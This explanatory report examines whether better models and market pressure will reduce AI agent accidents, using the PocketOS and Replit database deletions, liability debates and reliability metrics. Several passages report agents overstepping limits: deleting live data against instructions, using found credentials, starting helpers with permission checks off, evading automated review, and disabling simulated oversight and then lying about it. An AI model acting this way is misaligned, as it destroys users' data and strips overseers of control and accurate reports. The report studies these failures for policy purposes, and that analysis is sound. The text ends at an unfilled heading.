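# Whether Better Models and Market Pressure Will Correct AI Agent Accidents

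## Agent accidents and the case that they will correct themselves

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making purchases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that use tools and pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". This lack of oversight makes their mistakes matter more than a chatbot's, because somebody normally has to read a chatbot's wrong answer and act on it before it does harm, while an agent's wrong action can do harm at once.

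An agent accident is harm that an agent causes while trying to do a legitimate task, without a malicious user, an attacker or a hostile aim of its own. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on legal liability, cites a trivial case in which the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious one from July 2025, in which a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

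One view, self-correction for short, holds that better models and market pressure alone will reduce such accidents, without new legal duties. Contracts and the ordinary rules on compensation would stay in place. The best-known statement of a similar view appears in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University.

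### Accidents, misuse, attacks and misalignment

News coverage of agent accidents appears alongside reports of three other kinds of trouble. In misuse, the person directing the agent intends the harm, as when a fraudster has an agent collect personal details and write phishing emails. In an attack, an outsider turns an agent against its user. Researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data, though nobody documented harm to a customer. In misalignment, the system tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

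Researchers disagree about where accidents end and misalignment begins. Narayanan and Kapoor call a failure an accident when the system doesn't work as designed or commanded, and misalignment when it does but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted. Bengio and colleagues use a wider category, malfunction, for any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which includes both everyday unreliability and loss of control.

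An agent that oversteps its instructions fits neither scheme well. The Replit agent was repeatedly given a correct command and acted against it. That could be a slip, in which the agent failed to take the instruction into account, or it could reflect a disposition to finish the job whatever the instructions. After an agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS in April 2026, its explanation, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database*, included both "I guessed" and an admission that it had broken its rules. Such an overstep counts as an accident here if the agent was pursuing the task its user had set. Which explanation is right still matters for self-correction, because a model that gets better at finishing tasks will not necessarily get better at stopping when told to.

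Accidents make up a large part of the harm on public record. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 incidents and security findings disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, and classed 92 of them as safety failures that no adversary had triggered. Somebody suffered a real consequence in 87 of those 92, which is almost half of the 184 records in the catalogue with a real consequence. Of 199 vulnerabilities that researchers reported responsibly, only two came with real harm. The catalogue also covers physical machines and cases where a person acted on an AI's output, so not all 92 are agent accidents in the strict sense. The figures also don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many agent runs went well.

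### How self-correction would work

The technical half of the argument is that better models make fewer mistakes. A more capable model more often interprets an ambiguous request correctly, detects that a folder holds live data, and recovers from errors that would have derailed an older model. Progress has been fast. Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and models released since then handle far longer ones. A developer who fixes a fault in a model can also fix it for every customer, whereas an employee who learns not to delete the wrong table doesn't pass that lesson on to other employees automatically.

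Better models also help with supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor list control methods that companies can adopt without waiting for a law: giving an agent only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, stopping it automatically when it crosses a set threshold, and having a second AI system judge proposed actions before the agent takes them.

The commercial half of the argument rests on how buyers respond to accidents. A company whose agent double-charges its clients will hear about it, and can then switch to a competitor, insist on a fix, limit the agent to drafting, or postpone using agents. Each of these responses costs the seller revenue, so the seller has a reason to spend money on reliability before the next contract comes up. The buyer is often also the victim. A firm that gives a coding agent access to its own servers risks losing its own data, so it has a reason to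 want reliable agents even without regulation.

Delay may be the most powerful of these responses because it happens before any damage is done. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably in less critical settings. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work. They write that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, the company with the most cautious reputation, pulled ahead of more aggressive rivals, although regulators with the power to revoke licences contributed to that.

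Both halves have a weak point that their own defenders have noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan also co-authored *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with Stephan Rabanser, and the three report in their 2026 summary of the paper that accuracy has risen substantially while reliability has improved only modestly. Reliability here means how consistently and predictably an agent performs and how limited the harm is when it fails. On delay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, quotes the essay's description of the safety limits that slow adoption in highly consequential tasks as "often enforced through regulation", with the supervision of medical devices as an example. Existing law therefore produces some of the caution that looks like market discipline.

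### Who argues for it

Narayanan and Kapoor do not hold the pure version of the view. Their claim is that developers and deployers should carry the main responsibility for preventing accidents, that market forces will give them an adequate incentive "in many cases", and that safety regulation should fill any gaps. They also name three situations in which their optimism might fail:

- competition so intense that careful companies lose to careless ones;
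- a company so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, for instance one whose agent controls almost every consumer device and wipes the data on them;
- a control failure at an obscure company that leads to catastrophe, say because an agent escapes and copies itself, which they treat as misalignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation all went through races to the bottom on safety. They say this happened because companies could push the consequences of poor safety onto others. They add that market failures are common where regulation is absent because consumers find it hard to assess how safe a product is.

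The essay's phrase "normal technology" allows for new rules. A review in the law journal Jotwell predicted that readers would misread it as "no new rules," and interpreted it as a claim that society can control AI through its normal order. The journalist Derek Thompson says a new technology normally goes through an early period of safety chaos before regulation catches up, which implies that law will correct the problems after they have done damage.

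Others lean further towards the market. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* rejects the assumption that AI should be regulated in the same way as more mature products that can do harm. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* defends industry self-regulation and argues that history shows it "simply works", citing the American railroads' agreement on time zones and track gauges as a leading example. That example is weaker than it looks, because every railroad gained from a common timetable, while a company that pays to protect strangers from its agent gets no such return.

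Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules. According to his critic Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, Frazier argued that state rules would fragment the market and burden small developers, and that judges and state governments lack technical expertise. These reasons don't include a claim that markets will prevent accidents, but a moratorium without federal legislation would in practice leave much of that job to markets.

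### A formula for yearly harm

Much of this disagreement comes from people looking at different quantities. A developer points to falling error rates, a critic to the growing number of agents at work. A single formula puts the quantities in one place:

**yearly harm = N × p × (1 − c) × L**

N times p is the number of errors in a year. Multiplying that by (1 − c) gives the number of errors that nobody stops, and multiplying again by L gives their total cost. In an invented example, a retailer lets an agent decide refund claims, and the errors are refusals of refunds that the retailer owed.

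| Factor | Meaning | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, exposure | consequential actions agents take in a year | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| p, failure rate | chance that one such action goes wrong | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| c, catch rate | share of errors stopped before they do damage | 80% | 60% |
| L, average loss | mean cost of an uncaught error, rare large losses included | $200 | $200 |
| Yearly harm | | $20,000 | $60,000 |

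In the first year the agent makes 500 errors, staff catch 400 of them, and the remaining 100 cost $200 each, or $20,000 in total. The retailer then installs a model that errs half as often. The managers are pleased with it and give it three times as many claims, while the staff see fewer mistakes and check less carefully. The agent now makes 750 errors, staff miss 300 of them, and the harm triples to $60,000. Keeping the harm at $20,000 would have required the failure rate to fall to a sixth of its old level, about 0.08%.

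The example shows why a falling error rate cannot settle the question. The factors also move together, because a lower p persuades people to raise N and relax their checks. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), written for lawyers, argues that because AI decision-making is imperfect, deploying it more widely inevitably leads to some harm.

A defender of self-correction can fairly reply that more actions also bring more benefits, and that the harm per action, p × (1 − c) × L, is the better measure of whether agents are becoming safer. In the example, it stays at 20 cents. That may be good enough for a buyer who weighs costs against benefits, but three times as many customers now go without their money.

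L needs particular care because it is an average. Suppose the refund agent can also edit customer records, and one uncaught error in a thousand destroys those records at a cost of $1 million. The average loss then rises from $200 to about $1,200. Yet a retailer with 100 uncaught errors a year would see no such loss in roughly nine years out of ten, and would reasonably think its agent was cheap to run.

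### Who pays, and what the view needs

The formula measures harm to everyone, but a company's incentive to prevent harm depends on the share of L that falls on the company itself. Suppose an extra check would stop all 100 uncaught errors in the first year and cost $8,000. It would prevent $20,000 in losses, so it is worth having. But if the retailer bears only a quarter of the loss, through complaints and departing customers, the check saves the retailer just $5,000, and a manager who watches the budget will turn it down. The other $15,000 falls on people who may never learn that they were refused by mistake.

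The main objection to self-correction is that market pressure does not protect third parties, who neither sell the agent nor buy it. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who helped to draft a Rhode Island bill on AI liability, has made this objection most directly. Weil accepts that users who suffer harm can leave, demand compensation or avoid the product, although hidden harms and switching costs weaken that pressure. Third parties cannot respond in these ways. In one of Weil's examples, an agent told to start a profitable internet business chooses identity theft by phishing and covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong and might even be satisfied with the earnings, while the victims are not customers and have no business to withdraw.

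Noam Kolt, another legal scholar, considers market forces unlikely to deal with rare catastrophes, because the organisations that build AI systems do not bear the costs of harm spread across society (Kolt 2024). Sellers may also ship before lowering p, even when they know how to lower it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) observes that companies have an incentive to build AI faster than their competitors, while assuring the safety of large systems is costly and difficult.

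Self-correction therefore depends on two conditions. The failure rate has to fall fast enough to outweigh any growth in exposure, missed errors and average loss. Enough of the loss also has to fall on the seller or the buyer, who can prevent it. The first condition can hold for a while without the second if developers reduce errors for other reasons, such as winning customers with a more capable product. Errors that matter only to outsiders would then be the last to be fixed. Each condition is likely to hold for some agents and fail for others, because agents differ widely on these factors. For example, a coding agent confined to its owner's files differs on almost all of them from an agent that decides strangers' insurance claims.

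Whether agent accidents will correct themselves matters to lawmakers because it determines how much a narrow law leaves undone. Suppose a statute only requires developers to test whether their models could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would not cover an agent that empties the wrong customer's account. The only protections would be the buyer's contract, the seller's reputation and whatever general liability law a court is willing to apply. Contributors to Lawfare, writing about the developers of the most advanced models, think liability law has limited power to govern AI risk but could help to fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. If better models and market pressure do correct these accidents, leaving them out of the statute is sensible and spares everyone the cost of compliance, but if some kinds of agent are not corrected, the people they harm will have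 little protection.

People can be wary of regulating AI and still want rules for those agents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue against measures that restrict companies because of anticipated harms, burden people who are not directly responsible, or bypass the normal process of government. They are responding mostly to fears of misuse. If a legislature followed its ordinary process to require compensation for the victims of agent accidents, the law would respond to harm that has already happened, and the burden would fall on the companies whose products or decisions caused it.

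## Sorting accidents by cause

We can sort accidents by whether a more capable model would probably have avoided them, given the same instructions, permissions, software and backups. If so, progress in AI helps to correct them. If not, somebody has to change something other than the model. In a middle case, the more capable model avoids the accident only because its developer trained it to hold back as well as to perform.

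Several things usually have to go wrong together to cause a serious accident. The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is a good case to examine because both the customer and the cloud provider published detailed accounts of it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the accident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

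The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single delete command, which Railway's system carried out at once, without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live database. The backups were apparently deleted too, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

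The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Published accounts disagree about how much data was recovered. Techzine reported that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, which described the situation about 30 hours after the deletion. But on 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) shows. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke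 your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again "with all their data". The recovery is therefore well supported, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway.

The OECD entry is dated 27 April, but the AI Incident Database gives 24 April, which fits Crane's references to a Friday afternoon. The "30-hour outage" in some reports is probably a misreading. Crane had waited 30 hours for a definite answer on recovery, and by then customers were already working from the old backup.

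| Link in the chain | Who controlled it | Would a more capable model have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A credential in the test environment did not match | PocketOS | No |
| The agent chose to delete a volume without asking or checking | The model, with Cursor's safeguards behind it | Probably, if its developer also trained it to hold back |
| A file the agent could read contained a working token | PocketOS | No |
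| The token could delete live data | Railway, and PocketOS as its user | No |
| Deletion was immediate and had no undo | Railway | No |
| Backups vanished with the data, and the newest other copy was three months old | Railway and PocketOS | No |
| Recovery took until about 27 April | Railway | No |

Railway and Crane disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both have a point. As Abdelwahab describes them, the ordinary tokens differ in how much of an account they reach, so a customer could limit one to a single project. But Abdelwahab doesn't describe a way to limit one to changing domains, which is what Crane wanted.

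Crane believed that Railway had lost the backups because it stored them in the same volume as the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but Railway also kept separate disaster backups off site. Human error caused part of the delay. A Railway spokeswoman cited in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) said that a support engineer had assumed somebody else was already handling the case.

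Only one link in the table belonged mainly to the model, but if the agent had stopped to ask, PocketOS would have kept its database that afternoon. Limiting the token to domains would also have saved the database, and so, in practice, would a delay before deletion. A better model makes such an error less likely, while a restricted token blocks the deletion whichever model, script or employee attempts it.

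Crane anticipated the objection that PocketOS should have used a better model, and answered that it was already running the best one on sale. That was slightly out of date, since Opus 4.6 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in mid-April, according to Chandler. Crane's argument shows only that the best model of early 2026 wasn't good enough. The test results below are evidence on whether its successors are better at this.

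### Four kinds of cause

In March 2026 Anthropic published a list of four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a description of a safety feature for its coding agent:

- **overeager behaviour**, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve;
- **honest mistakes**, where it misjudges what an action will affect;
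- **prompt injection**, where instructions planted in a file or web page hijack it;
- **a misaligned model**, which pursues a goal of its own.

Agent accidents, as the term is used here, come from overeagerness and honest mistakes. The PocketOS incident involved both. A month earlier, Anthropic had illustrated these causes with an agent that uses a credential it happened to find and an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test one. The term excludes prompt injection, which is an attack, and cases where a model pursues its own goal, which are misalignment.

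Bengio and colleagues classify failures by technical fault instead. Their table of documented reliability problems covers invented facts, basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools, and poor coordination between agents. Nearly all of these are failures of competence, which one would expect a more capable model to make less often. The table has no entry for an agent that understands the task and has the skill to do it, but does more than it should.

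Neither list was meant to cover the people and software around the agent. Adding vague instructions and faults in the surrounding system gives four kinds of cause, and a single accident can involve all of them.

### Misunderstanding the task or the system

More capable models should help most with accidents caused by misunderstandings. The PocketOS agent said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions, but this one is consistent with the command the agent sent. A model that checked where the volume was in use would have had a good chance of discovering the error.

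Test results also support this. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, Anthropic gave models 500 requests to run code, read files or query databases without connecting the tools they needed. Earlier models often made up the output. Mythos Preview consistently said that it lacked the tool, and had the lowest error rate of the models tested. The test overstates the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had picked prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to fail.

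Progress on tests doesn't fully carry over to real work. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models could pass medical exams, but that models in one study gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They concluded in February 2026 that known techniques reduce failure rates, but that none could yet ensure the reliability critical fields require.

It also matters whether the remaining errors follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split the error into two parts:

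**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". At 0 the model always fails in the same way, and at 1 its failures have no consistent direction.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the less consistent its errors were. This was true even among attempts at the same coding task, where longer attempts scored about as well as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

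Scattered errors can become less common even as their share of all errors rises, so this result does not prove that better models have more accidents. Suppose a small model gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong and half of its error is scatter, while a larger model gets 20 wrong and 70% of its error is scatter. The larger model makes roughly 14 scattered errors, compared with 20 for the small one. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors overall and improved fastest on the hardest questions.

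The result weakens the hope that developers can fix each fault once for everybody. A developer can find and train away a consistent error, such as always mistaking a shared volume for a test volume. But if a model checks properly almost every time and occasionally guesses, there is no single pattern to remove, and a customer's two-week trial may never show the problem. Combining several attempts reduced the scatter in the study, but the researchers point out that this is impractical for many real actions because an agent usually cannot undo them and try again. An agent could still compare several plans before acting once. The models in the study date from 2025 and every main test had a clear right answer, so it is uncertain how far the trend holds for current agents on messier work.

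### Vague instructions

Some accidents begin with a request that leaves out something the agent needs to know. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. In another case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

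A more capable model can often fill such gaps from context and is better at noticing when something is obviously missing. The Mythos Preview card includes a second set of 500 prompts with an unfilled placeholder, a missing attachment or a reference to a conversation that never took place. Mythos Preview invented the missing material less often than the other models tested.

The harder cases are those in which the agent seems to have all the information it needs. If two jobs have similar names, only the user knows which one they meant, so even a more intelligent agent has to ask. Anthropic's experience with its safety feature shows how hard it is to judge when asking is necessary. The feature uses a second model to block actions that the user has not authorised, but it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model correctly recognised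 the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it read "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the second model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Written rules can have gaps too. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted against itself prohibited destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. Its wording did not cover deleting a cloud volume, which is not a git command. The rule's purpose is clear, and the agent applied it more widely when explaining itself afterwards, but a company that relies on such rules needs its agent to apply their purpose before it acts.

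### Taking more initiative than the user authorised

In theory, the argument that better models will prevent accidents is weakest for overeager agents, because they already understand the goal and may use extra skill to get past whatever stands in the way. But a more capable model can also better predict what its user would object to, and developers can train restraint directly. The system cards and launch reports of 2026 suggest that such training works, at least in tests.

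Anthropic built a test in which an agent takes over a half-finished job that is hard to complete without side effects. The agent is short of time and has no human to consult. Another model simulates the computer system, so the agent can't damage a real one. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and gave up too readily in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, gives the combined figures for earlier models, taken from Anthropic's chart.

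In a second test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before the destructive action and let each model being tested choose what to do next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a different test, which the company ran after agents it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to act on.

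| Test | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated live system: destructive action or giving up too soon | Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Opus 4.6: 8.2% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Real coding sessions resumed just before a destructive action | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
| Hard or impossible task: going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

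Each test puts the model where it is likely to go wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday work. They are more useful for comparing models, though the size of the improvement depends on the test. Mythos Preview failed a tenth as often as its predecessor in simulation, but only about half as often in the resumed sessions, which started from real work. OpenAI's zero comes from a test modelled on a known incident, so it is weak evidence about oversteps that nobody has seen yet. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, reports a broader simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. In that simulation, Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings as Sol and never tried to get around an automatic review that Sol had tried to evade in 5% of cases.

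Not every new model improves on the last. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse in its alignment tests than Mythos Preview, and that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 rated its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, rated GPT-5.6 Sol much worse than Anthropic's models on destructive actions and resistance to prompt injection. A model's restraint seems to depend heavily on what its developer chooses to train for.

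By September, the oversteps Anthropic reported had become rare. While monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around restrictions, for example by starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million completions.

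A related worry is that capable agents fail in new ways, because they find workarounds that a weaker agent would miss. Anthropic accepts a version of this, describing Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model up to that point and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs.

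The incidents behind that judgement mostly involved early versions of the model used inside the company. Some read credentials from the memory of running programs. One used a tool meant only for editing files to run commands. Another, asked to stop a single evaluation, shut down every similar evaluation that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Shutting down the evaluations took no special skill, and neither did the PocketOS accident, where the agent just searched for a key. Reading credentials from memory and misusing the editing tool did take skill, and a weaker agent would probably have stopped at an error message.

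So the worry is justified about the kinds of failure and the severity of the worst ones. The evidence on frequency points against it, since even those early versions took unwanted actions less often than Opus 4.6. However, when outside testers gave models a transcript in which an agent had already begun to undermine a research project, the later of two test versions of Mythos Preview continued undermining it in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The testers doubted that ordinary work would produce such a transcript, but the result suggests that a model can become less likely to start unwanted actions without becoming more likely to stop ones already under way.

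Anthropic also admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it began using them. Its automated tests had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers, which is where the incidents happened. A buyer who relies on published test scores would miss the same risks, and has less information than Anthropic did.

### Faults in the surrounding system

A better model will trigger a fault in the surrounding system less often, and might warn its user that a token grants too much access. Unless somebody acts on the warning, the fault remains for the next agent or badly written script to trigger. Abdelwahab explains, from the provider's side, that Railway's system treated the agent's command exactly as it would have treated one from an automated deployment program.

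Repair helps here, and commercial pressure can produce it quickly. Within about a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave anyone who deletes a volume by API command 48 hours to undo it, a change it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer what each token can do. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, responded similarly after a Claude Code agent deleted the platform's live database. According to Chandler, Grigorev added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, and changed nothing about the agent.

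Railway could have acted sooner. It already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but warned in its documentation that deletion through the API was permanent. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the grace period did not apply to API deletions. Railway says the improvements it discussed with Crane were already in development, but it added the undo window to the API only after a deletion that drew wide public attention.

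Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's official connection for AI agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on the user's machine, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent did its damage by going around the routes Railway had designed for safe use, and any agent that finds an old token on a disk can try the same. The 48-hour delay protects better because it applies whichever route the agent takes, but it covers only deleted volumes and would not by itself restore records an agent had overwritten inside one.

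## Measuring how fast failure rates fall

Developers rarely publish p, the chance that one consequential action by an agent goes wrong in everyday use, so a buyer or lawmaker usually has to estimate it from tests. A researcher gives an agent tasks with known correct results, counts the failures, and repeats the test with the next model.

This gives a failure rate per task, which is only a rough guide to p because a task may contain one consequential action or fifty. Many failed tasks also do no harm, as when a coding agent gives up and leaves the work unfinished. An agent that completes the job may still have deleted something along the way.

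Engineers in older industries define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why this definition doesn't yet fit agents. Users make requests that no designer listed in advance, the software around an agent keeps changing, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure. For example, if an airline's agent skips the identity check but changes the right booking, a test that looks only at the final booking would count that as a success.

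Tests also contain mistakes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular coding test and found material faults in 59.4% of them. If an agent really fails 1% of the time, a test with wrong answers to 5% of its questions can't measure that rate. Errors can also raise an agent's score. While checking one of their own tests, the Princeton researchers behind the reliability study found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website with the answers.

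Researchers have to run the same test on successive models to see a trend. Counting failures instead of successes also helps, because a rise in success from 90% to 95% halves the failures, while a rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.

### Two agents with the same average

An agent's average success rate does not show whether it fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so a company can find the failing tasks in a trial and give them to a person. The other succeeds on each task in four runs out of five, so a trial cannot identify which tasks to hand over, because any of them might fail next time.

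The Princeton researchers measure this difference with a score for outcome consistency:

**outcome consistency = the mean of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks**

Here p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent gets a given task right. The erratic agent has a p̂ of 0.8 on every task, so it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 on each task and overall. The steady agent has a p̂ of either 1 or 0 on each task, and both values give a score of 1, so it scores 1 overall. An agent that succeeded exactly half the time on every task would score 0.

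An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside accuracy. Testing each task only a few times also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. If each run has an independent 80% chance of success, an agent tested five times per task will succeed all five times on about a third of tasks by chance, and its measured score will average about 0.49 instead of the true 0.36.

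The researchers corrected this formula after publishing a first version of the study. The old formula overestimated the spread between runs, so any task with mixed results scored zero, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. The old score was therefore just the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Those scores ranged from 30% to 75% and are not comparable with the newer ones, which range from 0.55 to 0.87.

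Two other measures make the same distinction. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k and pass^k is q^k.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
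| Pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

Pass@k is the relevant measure when someone can check several attempts and discard the bad ones, as a programmer can with draft code. Pass^k is better for an agent that sends payments, because each attempt takes effect.

Current models differ widely on these measures. Vrdoljak and colleagues at the freelance network Toptal ran seven models five times each on 100 coding tasks, which they chose to be hard for leading models. A run received full credit only if it met every condition the task's author had set.

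| Model | Average score | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 |

Opus 5.5 and Astra are statistically tied on average score, but Astra succeeded on every attempt at 42% of the tasks it could solve, compared with 19% for Opus 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5 suits users who can check several attempts, while Astra suits users who need the first attempt to be right.

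### How the Princeton study works

The study divides reliability into four dimensions, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the types of action are between runs |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
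| | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with rephrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
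| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on the tasks the agent gets right |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together, in one figure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the worst breach is, in tasks that have one |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because rare disasters could be missed in a good average.

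The February 2026 preprint of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 14 models released over 18 months. The final version covers 15 released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in spring 2026. The abstract on the conference's website still gives the number as 14.

The study tested each model on two sets of tasks. It used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each have a short correct answer. The second set, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

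They ran every task five times under identical conditions and set the models' deliberate randomness to zero where they could. Some variation remains because small rounding differences on busy servers can change a model's output. To test robustness, they had another model write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of the agent's tool calls and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate model searched the record for broken rules.

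### What it found

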